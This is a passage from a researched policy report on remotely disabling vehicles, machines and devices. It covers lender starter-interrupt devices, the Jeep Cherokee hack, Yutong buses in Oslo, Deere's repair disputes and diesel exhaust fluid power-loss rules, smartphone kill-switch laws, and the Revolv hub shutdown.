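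NHTSA's report states that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Multiplication gives 227 million, and NHTSA does not explain why its range is lower. The agency may be assuming that most trips carry no real risk of a false alarm. Otherwise it has understated the number of errors by a factor of at least two or three, and perhaps much more.

Errors would probably not fall evenly on all trips. A breath sensor is most likely to be wrong about someone close to the limit, so it would be far more likely to wrongly stop a driver at 0.07 than one who had drunk nothing. NHTSA reports that error rates around the limit are still unacceptably high. A camera could also make mistakes about sober people, particularly if illness or tiredness changes how they look or drive. Stopping an exhausted driver might not be a mistake, though, because the part of the definition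 that covers driving performance mentions impairment without mentioning alcohol.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. At the 0.1% rate, and with 10,000 lives saved a year, there would be nearly 23,000 false stops for each life saved. Many people would reasonably reject the system if each stop meant a missed shift or a walk home at night, but it would look much more acceptable if the driver could blow into a breathalyser and leave two minutes later. The law requires the initial detection to be passive, but the definition does not rule out a voluntary second test.

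NHTSA could also reduce errors by concentrating on the drunkest drivers. In 2019, 68% of fatal crashes with a driver over the legal limit had one at 0.15 or higher, nearly twice the limit. A sensor that acted only at or above that level would rarely stop someone who had drunk little or nothing. However, the law sets its alcohol test at the legal limit, so Congress might have to amend the law first. In the notice and the reports since, the agency has not decided how accurate a system must be.

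### Lenders that switch off borrowers' cars

Remote switches are already common in subprime car lending. A starter-interrupt device is a small box wired into the ignition under the dashboard, with a mobile network connection and usually a satellite tracker. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender sends a command through a website, and the car will not start the next time the driver turns the key. In 2014 Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in the New York Times that about two million American cars had one, mostly cars bought with loans to people with poor credit.

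Lenders argue that the devices let them lend to customers they would otherwise turn away, and borrowers agree to the devices in their loan contracts. That consent is real but limited, because someone who needs a car to get to work and has only one offer of credit has little power to negotiate. The New York Times described a woman in Las Vegas who was three days behind on her payments and could not start her van to take her sick daughter to hospital. Other borrowers reported that their cars had shut down while idling at traffic lights, although the device makers maintained that their products only prevent a car from starting.

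Some lenders have also disabled the cars of people who had done nothing wrong. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, alleged in a lawsuit that the loan company USASF Servicing had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including when borrowers were not in default. The case involved no hacker or hostile government, only a company that had a cheap way to put pressure on its customers and lost little when it made a mistake.

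California allows these devices but restricts their use. Dealers who lend directly to their customers must disclose the device, warn the borrower before using it and provide a way to start the car for at least 24 hours in an emergency. Section 24220 contains none of these protections for a driver whose car classifies her as drunk, though a 24-hour override would make little sense for a driver who is actually drunk.

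### The Texas dealership

In early 2010, more than 100 people in Austin found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. All had bought their cars from the Texas Auto Center, a dealership that fitted its cars with starter-interrupt devices. Kevin Poulsen of Wired reported that the dealership at first thought the cars had mechanical trouble. Some owners missed work, while others had their cars towed or had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn.

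Police traced the commands to Omar Ramirez-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account on the website that controlled the devices, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's. He worked through the list of about 1,100 customers in alphabetical order. The trouble ended after the dealership changed its employees' passwords.

He did not need any technical skill, because the system worked as designed and any one employee's password was enough to disable any customer's car. A limit on how many cars one account could disable in a day, or a rule that a second employee must approve each command, would have stopped him early. Nobody was hurt, partly because the devices could not stop a moving car. The case is good evidence that insiders can abuse a remote switch, and that a few ordinary precautions would make this much harder.

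### The Jeep recall

Nobody had designed the Jeep Cherokee in the 2015 case to be stopped remotely. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, found that they could reach its entertainment system over the mobile network from many miles away. By rewriting the software on a chip between that system and the car's internal network, they could send their own commands to the engine, brakes and other parts.

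In July 2015 the researchers demonstrated this on Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had agreed to drive the Jeep on a motorway near St Louis without knowing what they would do. They cut the transmission while he was travelling at about 70 miles an hour, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. In other tests they could disable the brakes at low speed. Days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked the network route the researchers had used.

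Many owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. Blocking the attack on the mobile network was therefore very important, because it protected cars that did not yet have the repair.

The researchers had spent many months on the work and had warned the company well before they published, and no criminal is known to have used the flaw. Their demonstration still shows that a car with no official kill switch could be stopped remotely if it had an outside connection and a path from there to the controls. This matters for Section 24220 because a detector that can keep a car from moving would give attackers another component to trigger. Keeping the detector off any outside network would help, but only if no other connected part of the car could send it commands. NHTSA includes cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before it can propose a rule.

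### The Chinese buses in Oslo

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to know whether a foreign manufacturer could interfere with its electric buses. In 2025 it took two of them into a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined how they communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

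Yutong's bus could receive software updates over the air, while VDL's could not. Yutong also had remote access to the bus's systems for updates and diagnostics, including the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and the onboard cameras were not connected to the internet.

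Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to. Yutong said that it obeyed the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate and used the data for maintenance and improvements. The tests therefore establish that the company had the capability, but not whether anyone would use it. The capability alone is a serious concern for a transport authority, because a manufacturer can change its mind, or its government can overrule it, much faster than a city can replace its buses. Foreign users of American AI models have a similar worry.

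The Dutch bus was safer from interference by its maker, but its software was harder to fix. If someone found a flaw like the Jeep's, mechanics would have to visit every bus to repair it, while Yutong could send a correction to its whole fleet overnight. An operator can keep most of the benefit of remote updates if it controls the connection. Ruter found that it could isolate the Yutong bus by removing the SIM card, since all the traffic went through one point. It planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, firewalls, and a delay on incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them before they reached the buses.

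## Tractors that can be locked or slowed by software

Ruter could cut its Chinese bus off from the manufacturer by removing a SIM card. Owners of modern tractors have a harder problem, because they may need the manufacturer's software to repair a broken machine. Farmers have fought Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere machines, for years over access to that software. US regulators also required diesel tractors to cut their own power when their exhaust treatment failed. The regulators began to relax this requirement in 2025, after farmers complained that faulty sensors were stopping tractors that otherwise worked.

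### What the software controls

A tractor's engine, transmission and hydraulics have small computers called control units, which exchange messages over a network inside the machine. If a sensor reading falls outside the expected range, a control unit stores a fault code and may cut power or keep the engine from starting. A mechanic needs software to read the code and, after some repairs, to clear it. Certain electronic parts also need "pairing", which means using the software to make the machine accept a new part. Until that is done, the tractor may not run, even if the part is the right one.

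According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and for years it gave the full version only to authorised dealers. Withholding repair tools keeps a broken tractor out of use. Many newer machines also have a mobile connection and GPS, so someone far away can track a machine and send it commands, including a lock that can stop a working tractor.

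### The machines stolen from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer. They included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, DW reported. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last showed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves then found they couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely (CNN's report, carried in CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*).

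Nearly all of this account comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. He also told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts. The lock therefore reduced the thieves' gain but did not get the dealer's property back.

The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealership, Agrotek, with disabling the machines. If that is right, a business was locking its own stolen stock, as people lock a stolen phone, and few would object. But the writer Cory Doctorow, who campaigns against software locks, concluded that whoever could do this to looters could do it to farmers anywhere.

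Both readings are fair. A dealer's remote lock presumably works through Deere's own systems, so Deere could probably use it too, as could an intruder or a government with power over the company. The lock would work only on tractors with the right equipment, and many older ones have no modem. The case also does not show that Deere has ever locked a paying customer's tractor, and the American lawsuits against the company were about repairs.

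A lock that only the owner could trigger would keep most of the benefit. Agrotek could still have stopped its combines, and a farmer in Iowa would not have to trust Deere. Lenders might resist this design because a borrower who controlled the lock could keep using a machine after missing payments.

### From a licence to a right to repair

One objection to built-in disablement is that buyers do not fully own a machine its maker can disable. Deere gave this objection some support in 2015, when it told the US Copyright Office that a buyer receives "an implied license for the life of the vehicle" to use its software. On that view, a farmer owns the hardware but only has permission to run the software. Later that year, the government let owners of farm vehicles bypass software locks to make repairs. That permission was of limited use without the tools, and some farmers hacked their machines to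 get them running, according to an article in The Drive quoted by Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*.

In January 2023 Deere tried to settle the matter privately by signing a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organisation. Deere promised farmers and independent mechanics access to manuals and diagnostic tools on fair and reasonable terms. In return, the Farm Bureau agreed not to support right-to-repair laws, and Deere could withdraw if a legislature passed one. The memorandum did not cover changes that would override safety features or emissions controls. It also did not assign enforcement to a regulator or court, so farmers had little recourse if they thought Deere had broken its promise.

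Colorado passed the first state repair law for farm equipment three months later, and it took effect in January 2024. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) indicates that interest in such laws has continued to grow. Deere cannot withdraw from a state law, as it can from the memorandum, but a state law helps only the farmers in that state.

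Farmers began suing Deere in 2022, and their cases became a single class action on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers. They alleged that Deere had broken competition law by withholding repair software, forcing them to overpay dealers. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to provide digital repair tools for ten years, with "no finding of wrongdoing".

The payment averages less than $500 a farmer before legal costs, though people with large repair bills should receive more. The Drive reported that the settlement would return between 26% and 53% of the overcharges, compared with 5–15% in a typical case. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, the overcharges since January 2018 totalled about $190 million to $380 million. The money would go only to people who had paid authorised dealers to repair large equipment, and it would not compensate a farmer for a crop that spoiled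 while he or she waited for a technician to fix a combine. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) still described the deal as proposed in September.

The FTC brought its own case against Deere in January 2025, two years after the memorandum, with five states as co-plaintiffs. That June, Judge Iain Johnston refused to rule in Deere's favor early in the case, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal* that, after the farmers settled, Johnston asked whether the government still had anything to sue over.

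The FTC and Deere settled on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the repair resources its dealers have, including software to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. Deere will pay the states $1 million towards their costs. The order has legal force only once Judge Johnston signs it.

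Under the settlement, Deere does not have to share a new repair tool until more than half of its authorised dealers have it, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). Deere could therefore give a tool to 45% of its dealers and keep it from everyone else. But this would also leave most of its own dealers without the tool, so Deere has some reason not to do it for long.

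The settlement covers repairs, so farmers will be able to restart a tractor that has stopped because of a fault. The terms that the FTC lists do not restrict remote locking, and Deere has not promised to refrain from it.

### Deere's reasons for keeping control

Deere and other manufacturers have long argued that open access to their software would let owners disable safety features, defeat emissions controls and expose machines to hackers. No court has ruled on these arguments. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that repair advocates welcomed the FTC settlement, but that it raised questions about why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. Deere's engineers would have had to testify under oath at a trial.

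Deere reportedly defended itself against the FTC mainly on competition grounds. It called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because it does not sell them directly, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). That is a weak answer to farmers, since Deere still decided which businesses had the software needed to do the work.

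The emissions argument has fared worst. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers that they could no longer cite the Clean Air Act as a reason to withhold repair tools (EPA, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Some owners tamper with emissions equipment, but they do not need Deere's software to do it. The California Air Resources Board (2026) describes how an operator could fill the exhaust-fluid tank with water and clear the resulting fault with a generic scan tool.

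Safety is a more serious concern, because a badly repaired combine can kill someone. But farmers have always been free to repair their own brakes and steering, which are just as dangerous to get wrong. Deere has now agreed to give them the dealers' tools for ten years. Facing two lawsuits, it may have accepted a risk it dislikes, but it probably wouldn't have agreed if it thought the tools were too dangerous for customers to use.

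Keeping repair tools from customers did not stop determined people from breaking into Deere's machines. In August 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes showed a hacking conference that he had taken full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's touchscreen. He needed physical access to the hardware and months of work. Deere's new self-repair tool, Pro Service, connects to a machine by cable or Wi-Fi, so someone who stole a copy would still have to get close to each tractor. An intruder in the systems that send remote commands might reach thousands of tractors at once. Security is therefore a better reason to limit remote locking than to withhold repair tools.

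Pro Service has not yet changed much. According to a September 2026 Wired article quoted by Tsai, about a thousand people a day use it a year after its launch, and Deere seems to have had trouble making customers aware of it. The daily figure understates how many owners have the tool, since a farmer may need it only a few times a year. Even so, most electronic repairs probably still go through dealers.

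### Why diesel engines had to lose power

The same machines also had a limit that the government required. Most large diesel engines sold since the early 2010s treat their exhaust with a mixture of urea and water called diesel exhaust fluid. In the hot exhaust, the fluid forms ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to produce nitrogen and water. Nitrogen oxides trigger asthma attacks and help form smog and fine particles.

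A tractor's engine runs well without diesel exhaust fluid, and the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to everyone who breathes the air, so the owner has little private reason to pay for the fluid. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), a submission from eight environmental groups, estimates that a gallon costs $3.50 and cleans the exhaust from about 50 gallons of diesel.

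EPA therefore expected manufacturers to build in a penalty, which it calls an inducement. Sensors check the level and quality of the fluid, and if they detect a problem, the engine warns the operator and then loses power in stages. The decision is automatic, as it would be with the impaired-driver detection planned for cars.

Under the schedule in force until August 2025, farm machines began losing power within an hour, and within four hours their engines could only idle. Heavy trucks slowed to 5 miles an hour after four hours. In 2023 EPA had adopted a gentler schedule for new trucks, but it applied only from model year 2027 onwards and did not cover tractors.

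EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2025) offered manufacturers much longer schedules for reducing torque, the turning force an engine delivers, in both new and existing machines. The schedules start when the engine confirms a fault.

| | Before August 2025 | Under the August 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors and other off-road machines | Idle only after 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours. After 100 hours, either 50% less torque, or idle only or no restart |
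| Heavy trucks | 5 mph after 4 hours | 15% less torque after 10 hours or 650 miles, 30% less after 80 hours or 4,200 miles, 25 mph after 160 hours or 8,400 miles |
| Coaches | 5 mph after 4 hours | 10% less torque after 40 hours or 3,000 miles, 50 mph after 200 hours or 10,500 miles |
| Diesel pickups and cars | 5 mph after 4 hours | 45 mph after 80 hours or 4,200 miles |

A farmer working twelve-hour days would previously have lost the use of the tractor before lunch. Under the new schedule, the farmer has three days at full power and more than eight days before the final stage. Manufacturers may also let the operator restore full power up to three times per incident, for 30 minutes each time, enough to get the machine off a road or out of the rain.

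The relief is less certain than the announcement suggested. EPA (2025) listed a 50% torque reduction as the final stage for off-road machines, but also lets manufacturers limit machines to idling or prevent them from restarting. The guidance has no legal force, and manufacturers may keep their old schedules. Owners of existing machines also have to wait for new software. One truck maker's representative could not say when customers would get it, although newer trucks could receive it over the air, according to Transport Topics' *EPA to Curb DEF Shutdowns in New and Existing Trucks*.

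### How often the sensors were wrong

EPA's main complaint is that a failed sensor can cut an engine's power even when the urea tank is full and the exhaust is clean. It says a sensor error in 2021 caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall. Urea quality sensors, which check whether the fluid is diluted, have some of the highest failure rates of any part of the system.

The problem is real, but nobody has published a good measure of it. The administration relied heavily on what farmers and truck drivers told EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, on a tour of all fifty states. In February 2026 the agency demanded failure data from the 14 manufacturers that account for more than 80% of the market. It had the data by July, but the California Air Resources Board objected that the public record for EPA's next proposal did not include the analysis. The board also asked why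 the agency cited no complaints from construction companies, whose machines have the same equipment.

Estimates of the cost are hard to trust. In August 2025 the head of the Small Business Administration said that the longer schedules would save family farms $727 million a year. Seven months later her agency estimated that better sensors would benefit agricultural operators by about $4.4 billion a year. The two figures concern different measures and perhaps different groups of farmers, but EPA's announcements do not explain how either was calculated.

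The old rule still seems unreasonable, despite the shortage of statistics. A limit that takes effect in four hours is workable only with very reliable sensors or very quick repairs, and farmers often had neither. Many had to wait for an authorised dealer, because only dealers had the full software to diagnose the fault and restart the machine. The government's deadline and Deere's control over repairs made each other worse, so a farmer could lose days of a harvest to a false reading.

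In March 2026 EPA addressed the cause by allowing manufacturers to stop using urea quality sensors and rely instead on sensors that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. These sensors more directly detect the pollution that the law limits, since diluted fluid matters only because it makes the exhaust dirtier. EPA also confirmed that installing approved software to make this change on existing engines would not count as illegal tampering.

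### From power loss to warnings

EPA went much further in its *Proposed Rule* (2026), announced on 9 July, which would end the loss of power entirely for new trucks and off-road machines. Manufacturers would still have to monitor for faults, but the operator would get a continuous visible signal and a series of 90-second audible ones, according to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-Era Heavy-Duty Truck Rules*. EPA also asked whether it should let manufacturers make the same change to engines already in use.

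Critics expect many operators to ignore a warning that has no consequences for them. The California Air Resources Board reports that tampering with trucks in the state fell dramatically after power loss was introduced, though it gives no figure. Its inspectors have found trucks with tape over the warning light.

NRDC and its partners estimate that if 2% of heavy trucks ran without diesel exhaust fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by mid-century. For off-road machines in California, the state's regulator projected about 336,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides and 2,289 deaths from 2027 to 2050.

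These figures depend on guesses about how often owners would tamper. California assumed that they would tamper with 20% of off-road machines but only 4.4% of trucks. If deaths rise in proportion to tampering, using the truck rate for off-road machines would reduce their estimated death toll to about 500, which is still large for one state.

The claim that an engine without fluid pollutes up to 100 times as much fits trucks built to the 2027 standard. That standard allows 0.035 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, and NRDC assumes an untreated engine emits 4 to 7 grams. But the limit for most large tractors is higher, at about 0.3 grams, so a tractor with similar untreated exhaust would emit roughly 13 to 23 times its limit.

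EPA has no competing estimate. It says the proposal would keep almost 90% of the emissions reductions expected from its 2023 truck rule, but the California regulator found that EPA had not calculated the effect of removing power loss. EPA also has not shown that the longer schedules and better sensors failed. Most of a farmer's original complaint no longer applies if the farmer has 100 hours to fix a fault, a more reliable sensor and the software to clear the code.

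The ownership objection is also weaker here than it is against Deere, where a farmer who cannot pair a replacement part loses the use of his own property for somebody else's profit. Running a tractor without exhaust fluid pollutes the neighbours' air, and owning the tractor gives the farmer no right to do that. Ownership does give him a fair claim not to lose a harvest because of a broken sensor.

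The California regulator wants EPA to write the August 2025 schedule into its off-road rules and keep it. A House bill, the *DEF Monitoring Flexibility Act*, would turn that guidance into regulation within 180 days of becoming law. The European Union still requires off-road machines to lose power as well as warn the operator, so manufacturers that sell the same engine in both markets would have to keep the power-loss feature for Europe even if EPA dropped its requirement.

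Truck fleets were still waiting for EPA's final rule in mid-November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers could keep using the existing power-loss rules through model year 2028. For tractors already in use, the length of the grace period before power loss still depends on which software the manufacturer has installed.

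## Phones and home devices

Drivers and farmers have mostly fought shutoff switches that somebody else controls. Smartphone anti-theft locks differ because the owner controls them. Minnesota and California made these locks compulsory in 2014 despite opposition from the wireless industry, and most new phones now have one. Makers can disable many home devices by shutting down the servers the devices depend on.

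### The campaign for a phone lock

More than half of the robberies in San Francisco in 2012 involved a mobile device, as did three quarters of those in Oakland, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014). Thieves could erase a phone and resell it for hundreds of dollars, often abroad. In June 2013 San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, began the Secure Our Smartphones campaign to make manufacturers install technology that would leave a stolen phone useless. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, joined in August, according to the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013).

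The campaigners reasoned that nobody would buy a phone that couldn't be used. But a thief cannot tell which phones have a lock, so the deterrent works only if most phones have one. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) compared this to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80–95% of a population. The campaigners therefore wanted the lock on by default.

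CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, told federal regulators that a permanent kill switch carried "very serious risks". It assumed that the switch would be a message sent to the phone. Every operator would have to know the message's format, so the format could not stay secret, and a hacker could send the message to one number after another. Computerworld reports that CTIA feared hackers would disable the phones of police and defence officials, and warned that victims could not make emergency calls. A disabled phone would also be useless to an owner who recovered it. CTIA preferred downloadable apps, tougher penalties and a shared database that carriers would use to refuse service to stolen phones.

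These were sound objections to an irreversible message, but in September 2013 Apple released a different design, Activation Lock, which ties a phone to its owner's account. An erased phone will not work again until it contacts Apple's servers and someone enters the owner's password. There is no universal message to steal, and the owner can undo the lock. CTIA's database, by contrast, did nothing about phones resold in countries whose carriers did not use it.

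Gascón suspected that carriers were protecting the insurance they sold to customers, according to RCR Wireless. The carriers denied it and repeated their warning about hackers. The California bill cited estimates that carriers sold $7.8 billion of insurance products in 2013 and that replacing lost and stolen phones was a $30 billion business in 2012, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *New bill demands that smartphones have “kill switch” in case of theft*. These estimates show that the carriers had a financial motive, but not that it decided their position.

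In April 2014, Apple, Google, Samsung and the largest American carriers were among the companies that promised a free anti-theft tool on new phones from July 2015. This made it hard for the industry to keep arguing that a remote lock was too dangerous to install, though companies could still object to a law requiring the lock and to having it on by default.

### How the mandates passed

In May 2014, Minnesota passed the first state law requiring new smartphones to come with an anti-theft tool, or be able to download one, at no charge. The companies had already promised something close to this. An earlier proposal, H.F. 1952, would have made manufacturers and sellers jointly liable for phones that did not comply, according to *Varied “Kill Switch” Legislation Could Balkanize National Mobile Device Markets*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, opposed that bill partly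 because anti-theft apps were already widely available (CDT (2014)).

California's bill, SB 962, was stronger and had more trouble passing. Mark Leno, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2014 to cover any "advanced mobile communications device" sold from January 2015. On 24 April the Senate voted 19 to 17 in favor, two votes short of the 21 needed, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *SB 962* (2014). Leno then limited the bill to smartphones and delayed its start to July 2015, according to the amended text in the California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014). Two weeks after the first vote, the Senate passed it by 26 to 8. Ted Lieu, who voted for it, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress twelve years later.

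The delay gave manufacturers six more months to redesign their phones. In June the registered opponents still included Motorola, Nokia, Huawei, Sprint and T-Mobile. By August no individual phone maker or carrier was still registered, though CTIA and several business groups were. The Assembly approved the bill by 53 to 20, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that month.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), answered most of the objections:

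| Objection | Term in the law |
|---|---|
| Customers lose their choice | The phone prompts the owner to turn on the lock at set-up, and the owner can refuse or disable it at any time |
| A recovered phone stays useless | The owner must be able to restore it |
| Victims cannot call for help | The features to be disabled exclude 911 calls and emergency alerts |
| Officials may misuse the lock | Government requests to cut off service must follow an existing state law, which normally requires a court order |
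| Redesign is costly and rules may conflict | Older models that companies could not reasonably adapt are exempt, and cities cannot add their own rules |
| Shops get the blame for hacking | A seller is protected unless the maker had warned it of a flaw that nobody could fix |

The lock also had to survive a factory reset so that a thief couldn't erase it. Anyone who knowingly sold a phone without a lock risked a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

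In a letter to the Assembly, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), a civil liberties group, argued that the bill would create the technical ability to disable every phone sold in California, and that the law on government requests supplied a "legal roadmap" for using it. California had passed that law after the Bay Area's transit agency, which later supported SB 962, cut off mobile service in its stations in 2011 to disrupt a protest.

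EFF also complained that the bill did not specify who could trigger the lock. The final text doesn't either. It limits who may turn the protection off, but not who may lock the phone. Apple and Google connect their locks to the owner's account, but they run the servers, so a government could try to compel them to lock a phone. An owner can avoid this by opting out, though EFF pointed out that people rarely change default settings. Supporters were relying on that same habit to make the lock common enough to deter thieves.

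There seem to be no known cases of Californian officials using the locks to silence people. Civil liberties groups have still objected to switches controlled by someone other than the owner. CDT and EFF (2018) opposed a "hard kill" for phones smuggled into prisons, warning that attackers might hijack the signal or create their own, and that the system might disable the wrong phone.

### The hacking that CTIA predicted

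The mass attack that CTIA feared does not appear to have happened. The closest case was in May 2014, before either state's requirement took effect, when iPhone owners in Australia found their phones locked, with a message from "Oleg Pliss" demanding money. The attackers had apparently obtained account passwords and used Apple's Find My iPhone service. Apple said nobody had breached its systems, and owners who had already set a passcode could unlock their phones.

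CTIA was therefore right that outsiders would misuse a remote lock, but wrong about how widespread and permanent the damage would be. The attackers needed a password for each account and could not disable phones by going through telephone numbers in sequence. An intruder who took over Apple's or Google's servers might do much more harm. Twelve years without such an attack is encouraging evidence about well-defended, reversible locks, but it would not justify the irreversible message that CTIA had in mind.

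### Did thefts fall?

In February 2015 the three cities in the campaign announced large reductions. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) gives the periods they compared:

| City | Period | All smartphones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | January 2013 to December 2014 | 27% fewer thefts | 40% fewer |
| New York | January 2013 to December 2014 | 16% fewer thefts | 25% fewer robberies |
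| London | October 2013 to October 2014 | 40% fewer thefts | Not given |

The state mandates cannot have caused these reductions directly, because they took effect only in July 2015. PYMNTS reported that Apple's lock had been available since September 2013 and became the default a year later. The lock could therefore have contributed to the reductions, but the figures are before-and-after counts of police records with no comparison city.

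Other crime was also falling. According to Williams's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, robberies and thefts involving smartphones dropped by 27% in San Francisco, while robberies and thefts of all kinds dropped by 22%. Because the 22% includes smartphone crimes, the other crimes fell by less than that. If half of the crimes involved smartphones, the rest fell by about 17%. Policing may also explain part of the drop. The city's transit agency reported 77% fewer smartphone thefts after it used a $1 million federal grant to put more officers on its system.

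Comparing brands is more informative, because Samsung did not add a lock until April 2014. In San Francisco, thefts of iPhones fell by 38% in the months after Apple introduced its lock, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 12%. More police or a general fall in crime should have reduced thefts of both. Some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones, which would make the overall benefit smaller than the fall in iPhone thefts. But Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, pointed out that thieves still took far more iPhones, so the 12% rise in Samsung thefts offset little of the decline.

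The locks probably reduced thefts, but by an uncertain amount, and the laws deserve only part of the credit. Google and Microsoft promised to build locks into their next phone software after Minnesota passed its law, but they had also signed the industry's voluntary commitment. The clearest effect of the mandates was to stop companies from leaving the locks out.

### Britain's dispute over device numbers

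The locks did not end phone theft. Londoners reported about 80,000 stolen smartphones in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). About 80% were Apple devices, although Apple told the committee that 91% of its British users had Activation Lock on. A stolen phone still sold for £300 to £400 on the street.

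The Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the device numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reappeared. About three quarters had gone abroad, most often to Algeria and to China or Hong Kong. The companies said in written evidence that thieves mainly sold the phones for parts, which the MPs doubted, according to The Independent. The tracing data do not prove that the phones were in normal use, because even a locked iPhone contacts Apple's servers when somebody tries to activate it.

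Every phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that identifies its modem. British carriers already block the IMEIs of stolen phones, but the police said the international blocking scheme covered only about 10% of the world's network operators. Since October 2023 the police had been asking Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen, wherever it was, which would make the phone worth much less.

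Apple's Gary Davis worried that people would make false reports. He said more than 1,000 people a month already impersonated Apple's users to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. An abusive partner could similarly have someone's phone blocked. He also thought IMEI blocking would miss the market for parts, and complained that the police were not sending Apple enough requests about stolen devices. Still, he said IMEI blocking might be "a natural next step".

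Google's Simon Wingrove said the company could already block a stolen phone through the owner's Google account. Carriers had built the IMEI database for their own use, and he wanted the industry to agree on how to use it safely for other purposes. That concern justified working out a procedure, but it was a weak excuse for not having one after 18 months of requests.

When the police asked Vodafone about false reports, the company said it had seen no significant abuse of its own blocking. That evidence is helpful but incomplete, because a worldwide block by Apple or Google would harm the victim of a false report more than losing service from British networks, and so might attract more abuse. A mistaken block can be reversed, however, and requiring a police report would discourage some false claims. Davis said he was open to discussing reports that came from the police.

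Some MPs thought the companies were profiting from theft. Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, noted that replacing London's stolen phones cost about £50 million a year, and suggested that Apple would lose sales if the thefts stopped. Davis rejected this. Apple's annual revenue is more than $400 billion, so replacement sales in London seem too small to explain its policy. A more plausible motive is to avoid responsibility for disputes over who owns a phone.

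Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the committee that IMEI blocking would add a useful second layer of protection but not a "step change". In October 2025 the committee nevertheless urged the Home Secretary to take a firmer line with the companies. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said it was clear that "existing deterrents from tech companies are not working" (The National, 2025). Google replied that it had invested in advanced theft protection, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

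By June 2026, Apple and the police were sharing data on whether stolen phones reconnected to mobile networks, and Apple had made a worldwide security change. *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (The News International, 2026) reported that iPhone theft in London had fallen by 18% in a year and that the police gave the partnership much of the credit. As in 2014, the fall had more than one possible cause. Thefts had already dropped by about 15% in early 2025, and the police attributed that drop to enforcement. *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (Carey, 2026) also reported that a two-year police operation had halved thefts in one hotspot.

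### Home devices that die with their servers

An owner who locks a phone can unlock it again, but buyers of the Revolv hub could not reverse its shutdown. The hub cost about $300 and let people control their lights, locks and other home equipment from one app. Revolv had promised customers a lifetime subscription. Nest, Google's thermostat maker, acquired Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In 2016 Nest announced that the app and the hub would stop working on 15 May. Nothing was wrong with the hardware, but it depended on Revolv's servers.

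After customers complained, Nest offered to refund the price of the hub, though this did not cover the hours they had spent connecting their homes to it. The FTC looked into the shutdown and closed its inquiry that July without taking action, noting the refunds and the small number of hubs sold.

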